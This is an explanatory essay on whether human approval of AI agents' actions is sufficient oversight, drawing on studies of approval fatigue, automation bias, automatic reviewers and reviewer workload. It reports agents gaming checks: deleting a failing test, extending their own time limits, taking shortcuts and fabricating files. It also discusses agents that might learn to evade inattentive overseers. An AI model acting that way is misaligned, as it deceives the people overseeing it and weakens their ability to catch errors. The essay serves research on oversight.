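# Is a human in the loop enough for AI agents that act on public platforms?

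## What a human in the loop is supposed to do

An AI agent is a system in which a language model turns a goal into steps and carries them out with software tools and accounts. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces answers, an agent can run code, send messages, edit a web page or spend money. Some agents do these things on public platforms, which are services open to anyone, such as code hosts, social networks, encyclopedias and marketplaces. Agents on these platforms interact with people who never agreed to deal with them.

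The usual safeguard is a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve the agent's action before it happens. In a looser version, the *human on the loop*, the agent acts without waiting while a person watches and can step in. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, it told users that they were "always in control", since the system would ask permission before any consequential action (quoted in Passi and Singh, *The Oversight Fallacy*, 2026). Whether a promise like that holds depends on what the person is supposed to do, and people have expected several different things.

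### From a goal to a public result

Suppose someone asks an agent to find a bug in an open-source project (one whose code anyone may read and propose changes to), fix it and contribute the fix. The model first interprets the request and produces a plan: read the list of reported bugs, choose one, find the faulty code, change it, run the project's tests and submit the result. Software around the model then carries out the plan. It runs a search or edits a file, then returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls this software the harness. The harness also manages the agent's memory, credentials and any approval steps.

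Up to this point, all the work has stayed with the operator. The agent can work on an isolated copy of the project, and version control, which records every change to the code, lets a person see which lines differ and usually undo them. Zhu and Cai therefore consider coding unusually easy to check compared with other agent work, though they add that tests capture only part of what software should do. The agent then logs in to the code host under its operator's account and opens a pull request, a public proposal that the project adopt the change. A maintainer, often a volunteer, now has to read a stranger's code. Even if the operator later withdraws the proposal, the maintainer can't recover the time already spent on it.

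The *developer* built the model or the agent software. The *operator* started the agent and gave it a goal, an account and permissions. The *platform* is the code host. The maintainer and the people who will later run the maintainer's software are *third parties*, people whom the agent affects but who are neither its developer nor its operator.

Zhu and Cai write a working agent as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which it acts, and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. They deliberately leave third parties out of U. Third parties can bear the consequences without having delegated anything, so they need their own channels for notice, for contesting what happened and for remedy. An approval prompt, which is the agent's request that a person allow one particular action, goes to U or to someone acting for U, so the maintainer never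 sees it.

Approving an agent's actions is harder than it sounds, even for the operator. Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the *goal-plan-execution gap*. The user delegates both the action and the judgment about how to do it. The agent can make mistakes when it turns the goal into a plan and when it carries out the plan. The agent in the example might pick a "bug" that the maintainers regard as intended behaviour, or it might get the tests to pass by deleting the one that failed. Something similar to deleting the test happened in 2024, when the company Sakana AI was testing a system for automating research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

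In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, the team asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. This meant averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed, so the answer fell within the accepted tolerance and passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went back through the agent's steps. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a person who looks only at the final output can approve work that someone who had seen the steps would reject.

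### Where the idea came from

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea of a human in the loop to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, each of which gave the person a different task.

In aviation and industrial plants, the person's job was to keep a largely automatic system from doing harm. Bainbridge (1983) wrote the classic critique of this arrangement, *Ironies of Automation*, mostly with process plants in mind. She observed that designers automated what they could and left the operator to monitor the machinery and take over when it failed, but that automation made both tasks harder. Manual skill fades without use. An operator who has to take over suddenly also does not know what the plant is doing and needs time to find out; manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to do so. Even a highly motivated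 person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. And if a computer decides faster than a person can, and on more variables, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. One consequence, according to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), is that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at and would be useless if they had to take over.

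Bainbridge's point about real-time checking applies rather well to agents, because they generate intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them. Her half-hour limit applies less well, because it concerns long quiet periods and an agent's operator may face a steady stream of requests.

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" come from the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined an in-the-loop weapon as a robot that selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, and an on-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force under an operator who can override it. It counted on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous if their operators supervised so little that they might as well be absent. The US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons the same month, November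 2012, and last updated it in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires designs that let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This means human involvement, rather than manual control, in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

The directive also requires realistic testing, training, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and approval from senior officials both before formal development and before fielding. An agent's operator may have none of these protections.

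Policy, more than engineering, can determine whether a person is in the loop or on it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone. Its maker has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but in the field the operator reportedly makes the final call on each target. Similarly, users of software agents can often choose which actions require their permission.

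In machine learning, the person in the loop labels data, gives feedback or validates outputs, and developers use the results to train the model. Mitchell and colleagues point out that today's agents combine all three traditions. The user has to prevent harm and authorise consequential actions, and may be producing training data while doing so. They worry that if developers count approvals as evidence of success, a tired user's quick approvals could train the system to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that win approval without deserving it. They do not measure this effect in deployed agents, but their argument about incentives is a reason not to treat a high approval rate as proof that an agent is behaving well.

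### What the person is there to do

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers rarely say what they want the human for. They define a human in the loop narrowly, to match the way lawmakers tend to think, as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm. This excludes the people who designed the system or chose its training data. They deliberately do not require the person to be effective, because the law so often inserts people who cannot be. They also note that whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. A lift has no human in the loop if its task is moving between floors, but it has one if the task includes choosing the floor. By the same reasoning, a company could say that an operator who typed one goal on Monday was in the loop for everything the agent did that week.

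Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human in the loop, some of which, such as preserving jobs, have little to do with safety. Four of the roles seem to matter most for agents on public platforms.

One job of a human in the loop is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of the ones a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the comparison is only suggestive. Review probably helped, but nearly half of the reviewed accusations were still wrong.

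Authorising is a separate matter, because an action can be free of errors and still be one that nobody had the right to order. Zhu and Cai give the example of the instruction "Handle my travel", which doesn't say how much the agent may spend or whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket. A person can settle these questions with a yes or no, but only for their own money and accounts. The operator in the coding example can permit the use of the account, but that doesn't mean the maintainer has consented.

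The person may also be there to use judgment in cases that a general rule fits badly. Crootof and colleagues describe a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A physician who knows that the patient refuses transfusions will adjust the estimate. For a pull request, the equivalent knowledge is mostly social, such as whether the project wants machine-written contributions.

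A human in the loop may also be there to carry responsibility. Crootof and colleagues accept that this can be legitimate if the person has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Otherwise the person becomes what other scholars call a liability sponge or a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure that others designed into the system. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. Neither helmsman had realised which station was steering, because the notice on the screen was too small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a computer science paper, similarly argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and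 that the law should avoid making scapegoats.

An operator can take responsibility for an agent's action without checking it for errors. A log showing that the operator clicked "allow" may be all a company needs to assign responsibility, but it is not evidence that anyone looked for errors.

### What the person needs

Passi and Singh give four conditions for effective oversight. *Knowledge* means understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. *Observation* means seeing enough of its work, including the intermediate steps. *Control* means being able to limit its tools, its data and the actions it may take unprompted. *Intervention* means being able to pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the agent in time.

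Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control, so a stop button doesn't help an operator who can't tell when to press it. When the agent that deleted a failing test asks whether to submit its change, the operator can refuse, but the prompt doesn't mention the deletion. An operator who hasn't read the changed lines has no reason to refuse, and one who has read them but doesn't know the project may mistake the deletion for routine cleanup. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed tended to provide intervention and sometimes control but neglected knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

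They also distinguish three practices by timing. *Steering* happens before the run, when the operator sets limits, supplies context and revises the plan. Steering could have ruled out deleting tests, if the operator had thought of it. Sparse instructions leave the agent too much discretion, but writing exhaustive ones takes the work that delegation was meant to save. *Monitoring* happens during the run and includes most approval prompts. It is made less effective by the speed of the work, by approval fatigue (declining attention after many prompts) and by automation bias (the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong).

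*Auditing* comes afterwards, and the records can be very long. In one study that Passi and Singh cite, researchers asked a team of five cooperating agents which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. Auditing can also come too late. Zhu and Cai remark that if an agent does something irreversible before it asks, the exchange only notifies the human and gives them no control.

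Passi and Singh studied scientists whose project was to evaluate agents, so they had expertise and a reason to look closely. Ordinary operators will probably find it harder to check an agent's work. The maintainer is in an even worse position because she could not steer the agent or watch it run, yet she ends up auditing its work, usually without the log.

### The question, more exactly

Whether human approval is enough depends on the action and on whom the approval is meant to protect. A draft that the operator can delete needs fewer safeguards than a public accusation or a payment. An operator who protects their own account and money well may have little reason to protect a maintainer's time.

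What a human in the loop has to do also depends on volume. If an agent gets each task right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets k tasks in a row right with probability pᵏ. At 99 percent reliability, it has only about a 37 percent chance of completing a hundred tasks without a mistake, so somebody has to find the mistakes. Volume can also build up at the receiving end. If a thousand operators each carefully approve one pull request to the same project, its maintainers still have a thousand to read.

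There are three main answers to the question:

- Keep human approval and improve it, with better information, deliberate pauses, training and rest for the people who approve, as Mitchell and colleagues urge.
- Move people to fewer and larger decisions, so that they set the bounds of an agent's work and review whole batches of it instead of single steps.
- Rely mainly on other mechanisms, such as limits on resources, operations and spending that software enforces whether or not anyone is paying attention, together with rules and remedies that reach beyond the operator.

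## How well people catch dangerous actions

All three answers depend on how often people refuse a dangerous action when an approval prompt shows them one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a large controlled test of this in August 2026 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The article announced that the company's coding agent would stop asking many subscribers to approve individual steps.

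### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

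The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6 percent). Anthropic compared their decisions with those of auto mode, its automatic reviewer, which uses another model instead of a person to allow or block an agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

These counts also suggest how much people would have added as a second check. The reviewer model let 116 commands through, and the testers caught 6 of them, about 5 percent. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the model alone. The commands the model missed seem to have been hard for people too. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful cases instead of clicking through everything, but the experiment didn't test that.

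People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands that came later in a session, about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17 percent early on. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking anyone's attention over time. If faster clickers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the drop reflects that difference between testers.

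There are other reasons to be cautious about the 13.6 percent figure. Anthropic sells the product, and fewer interruptions make it more attractive. The same article reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests. The testers had none of their own work at stake, which probably made them less careful than a developer whose database is at risk. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and it isn't clear which effect was larger. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can estimate an average but can't show whether some people are reliably vigilant, or whether people check more carefully after learning that they missed one.

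The article also doesn't report how often either side stopped harmless commands in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Some evidence on false alarms comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which reported that the reviewer had a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. The reviewer also missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what its user authorised. Anthropic said then that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the August result leaves 11 percent of the harmful actions unblocked.

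The exact percentage may not carry over to developers at work, but these doubts are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6 and 89 percent. However, the comparison is between an automatic reviewer and the way these testers approved actions, which is not the same as careful review.

### Tests with more to find

Other experiments have produced higher figures. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, though about 34 percent of the commands were threats and the players knew the game was testing them. Even so, 7 percent of players approved every prompt, and only about a fifth caught every threat while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

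In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent that took 18 actions in a simulated day, involving email, travel, money and private data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that overreached.

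Their decisions varied a good deal with the action. Only 7 of the 34 let the agent post publicly that they were travelling, but 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. The call looks harmless to the traveller, but it takes up airport staff's time. A single item can't establish that people approve more readily when the burden falls on someone else, but an operator's approval offers outsiders little protection against this kind of action.

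Agents also ask people to judge finished work, where errors can be harder to see than a dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect, such as breaking one of the less obvious requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

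Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. They usually didn't suspect the ones they missed, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Programming skill helped, with beginners fixing 17 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

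*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether better displays help people oversee agents, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web while the user sees a *trace*, a record of the agent's plan, its steps and screenshots of the pages it visited.

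In the initial study, participants ran tasks with the existing display. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

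The researchers then compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart emphasised the agent's process, a short text cited its evidence, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the citations and 65 percent with the specification. The tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow but can hide a mistake within one step.

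The final study put the specification into a new interface and tested it against the old one. Each participant judged eight finished tasks, four with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9 percent with the old interface and 77.1 percent with the new one. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The improvement came entirely from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the old interface.

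Participants were faster at correctly spotting a wrong answer with the new interface, taking about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one. These estimates are rough because there were only 12 participants, but they are still a reason not to judge an oversight tool by how confident its users feel.

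| Source | Who checked | What was wrong | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Dangerous command | One per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with basic Python or better | Silent defect in code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | 12 technology employees | Wrong answer | Half of tasks | 54% |
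| Yan, approving every action | 34 people outside software | Action beyond the request | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Wauters | Players of an online game | Threatening command | About 34% of commands | About 66% |

The lowest rate comes from the only study in which danger was rare. The tasks and participants differ too much to attribute the whole difference to rarity, but dangerous requests are also rare in ordinary work, so everyday approval is probably closer to the Anthropic result than to the game. Another weakness is that all five studies are artificial. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial verification tasks and that research on how people oversee it in real settings is only beginning.

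### What users do with real prompts

Records of actual use fill part of this gap. Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts; its March figure was 93 percent. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all of them were safe.

When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Many of these rejections presumably have nothing to do with danger, since a user may just want the work done another way. But they suggest that people who approve single commands with little scrutiny will still read and push back when they have a view on the question.

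Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed whole interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a script can do almost anything. About 62 percent had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

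*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. It attributes 80 of these to automatic approval and 31 to prompts that gave the user too little information, with some overlap. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script contains.

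Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm and for whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Flagged sessions are also not typical. The result is consistent with the experiment but adds only modest support.

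Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Code review can miss dangerous actions because an agent can read a password file or send data elsewhere without changing the code.

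Knowing about the risks did not seem to help. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported no such knowledge. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard about and how closely they reviewed actions. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven action types. Developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve four of the riskier action types without close review. These findings rely on self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers as a whole.

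In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely people scrutinized an agent's actions also varied with their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. They warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired.

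### Interrupting instead of approving

Switching off prompts need not mean giving up supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, looked at how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people who had used the product around ten times. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

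Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This reading is plausible and counts against the view that people who stop approving each action have stopped paying attention.

Anthropic's findings don't show that experienced users catch dangerous actions, however. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic didn't plant dangerous actions to see whether experienced users would stop them. It also acknowledges that these users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's default settings steer newcomers towards approving. Software is also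 easier to test and review than most other work, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

The longest stretches without human input are getting longer. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In a separate sample of customers' agents, people had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Both percentages are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

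Anthropic concludes that rules should not require a person to approve every action, and that the ability to monitor and intervene is what matters. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but its August experiment suggests that compulsory approval can achieve very little. Whether interruption achieves more depends on whether the user can still stop or undo the action after noticing it. A user can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong file and restore the file, but can't stop a message the agent has already sent to a stranger.

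### Why attention fails

Approval fatigue is the easiest cause to see when people miss dangerous actions. Each prompt interrupts the user's work, and reading it carefully takes time but rarely reveals a problem, because nearly every request is safe. After enough prompts, the user approves by habit. The design of the prompts makes this worse. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little to judge by.

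Fatigue can't fully explain why people miss dangerous actions. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands.

Automation bias can occur even in a short session. A person who sees the agent's answer before forming their own view tends to look for signs that it is right. Many of the people who accepted wrong answers in the Magentic-UI studies did this, checking whether the steps were sensible or the arithmetic added up and missing the error elsewhere. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

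People become less vigilant when an agent performs well. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Their experiment suggests that vigilance may fade after just one correct task. When a silent defect came directly after a task that had visibly failed, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

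People who delegate a task can also lose *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is going on and understanding what it implies. People who do the task themselves gain this awareness as they work, but those who delegate have to reconstruct what happened from the agent's record, often after turning to something else. A command to delete a folder may be harmless if the folder holds temporary files and disastrous if it holds the only copy of someone's work. The prompt looks the same in both cases, so the user needs to know what happened earlier to tell them apart. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58 percent of developers found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents.

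These causes contribute to Bainbridge's irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for rare failures as the machine performs better. The person approving an agent's actions may therefore get worse at catching its mistakes as the model becomes more reliable.

A safer agent can reduce harm overall even if its user catches a smaller share of its dangerous actions. Suppose an agent becomes ten times less likely to attempt something dangerous, while its user's chance of catching such an attempt falls from 50 percent to 14 percent. The rate of dangerous actions that get through still falls by a factor of nearly six, although their number rises if the agent's workload also grows tenfold. The user's lower catch rate is a reason not to count on the person for a fixed share of the protection, but it isn't by itself a reason to prefer a worse agent.

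### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge. They argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities it requires, and that training could then make the problem worse.

Ben Green made an earlier version of this argument in his critique of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He objected that people often cannot perform the checks these policies require, so the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems. Those systems mostly gave an official a prediction or score to consider, whereas agents take a long series of actions, many of which depend on earlier ones. The person checking an agent's work is also usually the user who wants it finished. That user's reactions may become training data, so weak oversight could affect later versions of the system.

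The argument can be set out as a chain, and its links differ in how well the evidence supports them.

1. *People who rely on automation lose skill and vigilance.* Research on other kinds of automation supports this, and Mitchell and colleagues review a good deal of it. For agents the evidence is thinner, consisting largely of short studies and users' own accounts. They also cite early brain-recording evidence of reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but essay writing is some distance from reviewing commands.
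2. *Worn-down overseers approve things they should refuse.* Anthropic's experiment found a fall in detection within a single session, subject to the doubt about comparing different testers. It says nothing about a decline over months or years, and nobody has yet measured one in people who supervise agents.
3. *Developers treat approval as a sign of success.* Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users disapprove. How much weight careless approvals of individual actions carry in training is not known.
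4. *Models learn to win approval from inattentive people.* This is conjecture for agents. The nearest evidence comes from chatbots, where users prefer models that validate them more often than other people would.

If all four links hold, the process forms a feedback loop, because a model trained on quick approvals gives its users even less reason to look closely. This can happen without any developer intending it, because the model is optimised for approval rather than for what developers want, which is correct action that someone has scrutinised.

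Mitchell and colleagues also describe a worse version, in which an agent works out which failures its overseer is unlikely to notice and limits its misbehaviour to those. Researchers have observed agents concealing failures, for example by fabricating a file they couldn't obtain, but that is less sophisticated than working out what a particular person tends to miss.

One objection is that the cognitive effects are real but modest, and that they will shrink as users get used to agents, much as people learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. If so, designs based on today's findings would address a temporary problem.

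Mitchell and colleagues give three replies. First, an agent demands more of its user than a search engine does, because it asks for authority to act in the middle of a running plan, while a search engine returns a document to evaluate. Second, reports of people struggling to stay engaged are already accumulating. Third, agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them, and some improvements make the overseer's job harder. Mitchell and colleagues cite a finding that training models to reason better also made them more prone to invent tools or misreport what a tool had returned.

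The first reply seems the strongest. Accumulating reports show a problem now, which is consistent with the objection, but they can't show that it will last. The speed of change matters more, though it could also support the objection, since new models may make fewer of the mistakes that people miss.

The experiments offer some support to both sides. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. They seem to have adapted within one sitting. Users at work seldom get such feedback, however, because a harmful action they approve may not come to light for weeks, if at all. Participants who often delegated work to agents were neither better nor worse at finding defects than those who didn't. This counts slightly against the claim that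 oversight wears people down, but 36 participants are too few to settle the question.

Outside the laboratory, many people have learned to switch off the approval prompts and step in later. That can work well for the operator, who can usually restore a file. It protects the maintainer less, because the pull request may already be in her queue by the time the operator steps in.

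## How many actions people can review

Even a reviewer who never got tired could look at only so many actions in an hour. The number of people an operator needs is:

reviewers = agents × actions per agent per hour × share reviewed × seconds per review ÷ 3,600

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each takes 20 consequential actions an hour, or 160 in a working day. For comparison, Anthropic says that with permission prompts, developers face "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions daily. If a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each action, the company needs about 167 people reviewing without pause. To cover nights and weekends too, it would need about 700 reviewers working 40-hour weeks.

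This works out at one reviewer for every six agents. Someone who runs a single agent would spend ten minutes of each hour approving its actions, which is tedious but possible. So people can still approve the actions of a large number of agents, provided each agent has its own attentive operator. Approval becomes difficult when one person runs dozens of agents, or when the work of many operators' agents arrives in one place.

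### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, so the company's agents take two harmful actions an hour. If reviewers catch 13.6 percent of them, as Anthropic's testers did, about 1.7 an hour get through. A reviewer who checks 120 actions an hour would see a harmful one about every 83 hours, or once in two working weeks. The testers saw theirs within a single session, so real reviewers might catch a smaller share.

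A filter could send 2 percent of actions to people and let the rest go ahead. People would then see 400 actions an hour, which three or four reviewers could handle. But even if the filter caught 89 percent of the harmful actions, the share that Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked in the same experiment, only about one flagged action in 225 would be harmful. Almost all the actions reviewers see would still be false alarms.

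If there are h harmful actions an hour, the filter flags a share f of them and reviewers catch a share d of those, then h × (1 − f × d) get through. With d at 13.6 percent, that is 1.76 an hour, or about 42 a day, which is slightly more than when people reviewed everything. With d at 80 percent, it falls to 0.58 an hour, or about 14 a day.

Real filters trade false alarms against misses. In Anthropic's March figures, the two stages of its automatic reviewer together flagged 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of the ones that overstepped the user's wishes. The fast first stage alone flagged 8.5 percent and missed 6.6 percent. The table applies these rough rates to the example as if each flag went to a person.

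| What people review | Actions per hour | Reviewers at 30 seconds each | Harmful share | Harm getting through per hour, 13.6% caught | Harm getting through per hour, 80% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20,000 | 167 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.73 | 0.40 |
| Illustrative filter | 400 | 3.3 | 1 in 225 | 1.76 | 0.58 |
| Anthropic's first stage | 1,702 | 14.2 | 1 in 911 | 1.75 | 0.51 |
| Anthropic's two stages | 82 | 0.7 | 1 in 49 | 1.77 | 0.67 |

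If reviewers catch only 13.6 percent, the choice of filter has almost no effect on safety but greatly changes the amount of labour needed. The company could use some of the time saved to review flagged actions more carefully. If it kept all 167 reviewers and used the illustrative filter, each flagged action could get 25 minutes of review. It is uncertain how much this would raise detection, because the testers' rate came from quick approvals and the 80 percent is an assumption.

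The company could also block everything the filter flags. This would stop 1.78 harmful actions an hour, more than the good reviewers stop, but it would also stop about 398 harmless ones. Reviewers in such a system mostly add value by releasing harmless actions, and a careless reviewer makes it less safe than blocking every flagged action without review.

### The time it takes to read one case

Thirty seconds is enough to read a command, but often not enough to find out what led to it. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) studied Magentic-One, whose agents include a planner, a programmer and a web browser. Its log about presidents' birthplaces has 90 messages and 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute, and its answer was wrong. A question about a baseball player's 1977 season produced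 71 messages, 6,368 words and another wrong answer.

Epperson and colleagues gave these logs to six people with computer science backgrounds and asked them to find the errors. Participants using a tool that let them edit the agents' messages read for about ten minutes on average before trying a change. They already knew the run had failed and what the right answer was, which a reviewer normally doesn't know. Eight other people then received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the correct answer, and two of them succeeded.

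If each flagged action in the example took ten minutes to understand, the 400 an hour would need 67 reviewers instead of three or four. Records can also be much longer than Magentic-One's. Passi and Singh estimate that a typical context window, the text an agent has available at one time, can hold about 130,000 words, which would take nine hours to read. One log may cover many actions, so reviewing a whole run takes less time per action, but by then the agent has already acted.

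### When reviewers fall behind

The formula gives an average, but requests don't arrive evenly. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for building rules into agent software, treats requests for human review as a queue, in which waits rise steeply as reviewers approach full load. Suppose four reviewers can each handle an average of 120 requests an hour, or 480 in total. If 400 requests arrive at random each hour, the average wait in this model is about 30 seconds. At 475 requests an hour, it is about 12 minutes. Three reviewers can handle only 360 requests an hour, so if 400 arrive, the backlog grows by 40 an hour indefinitely.

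*SARC* counts review as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time available to undo the action. If nobody can answer in time, the framework requires the software to refuse the action. This seems right for actions that affect outsiders, because software that goes ahead when reviewers are busy removes the safeguard when there is most to check.

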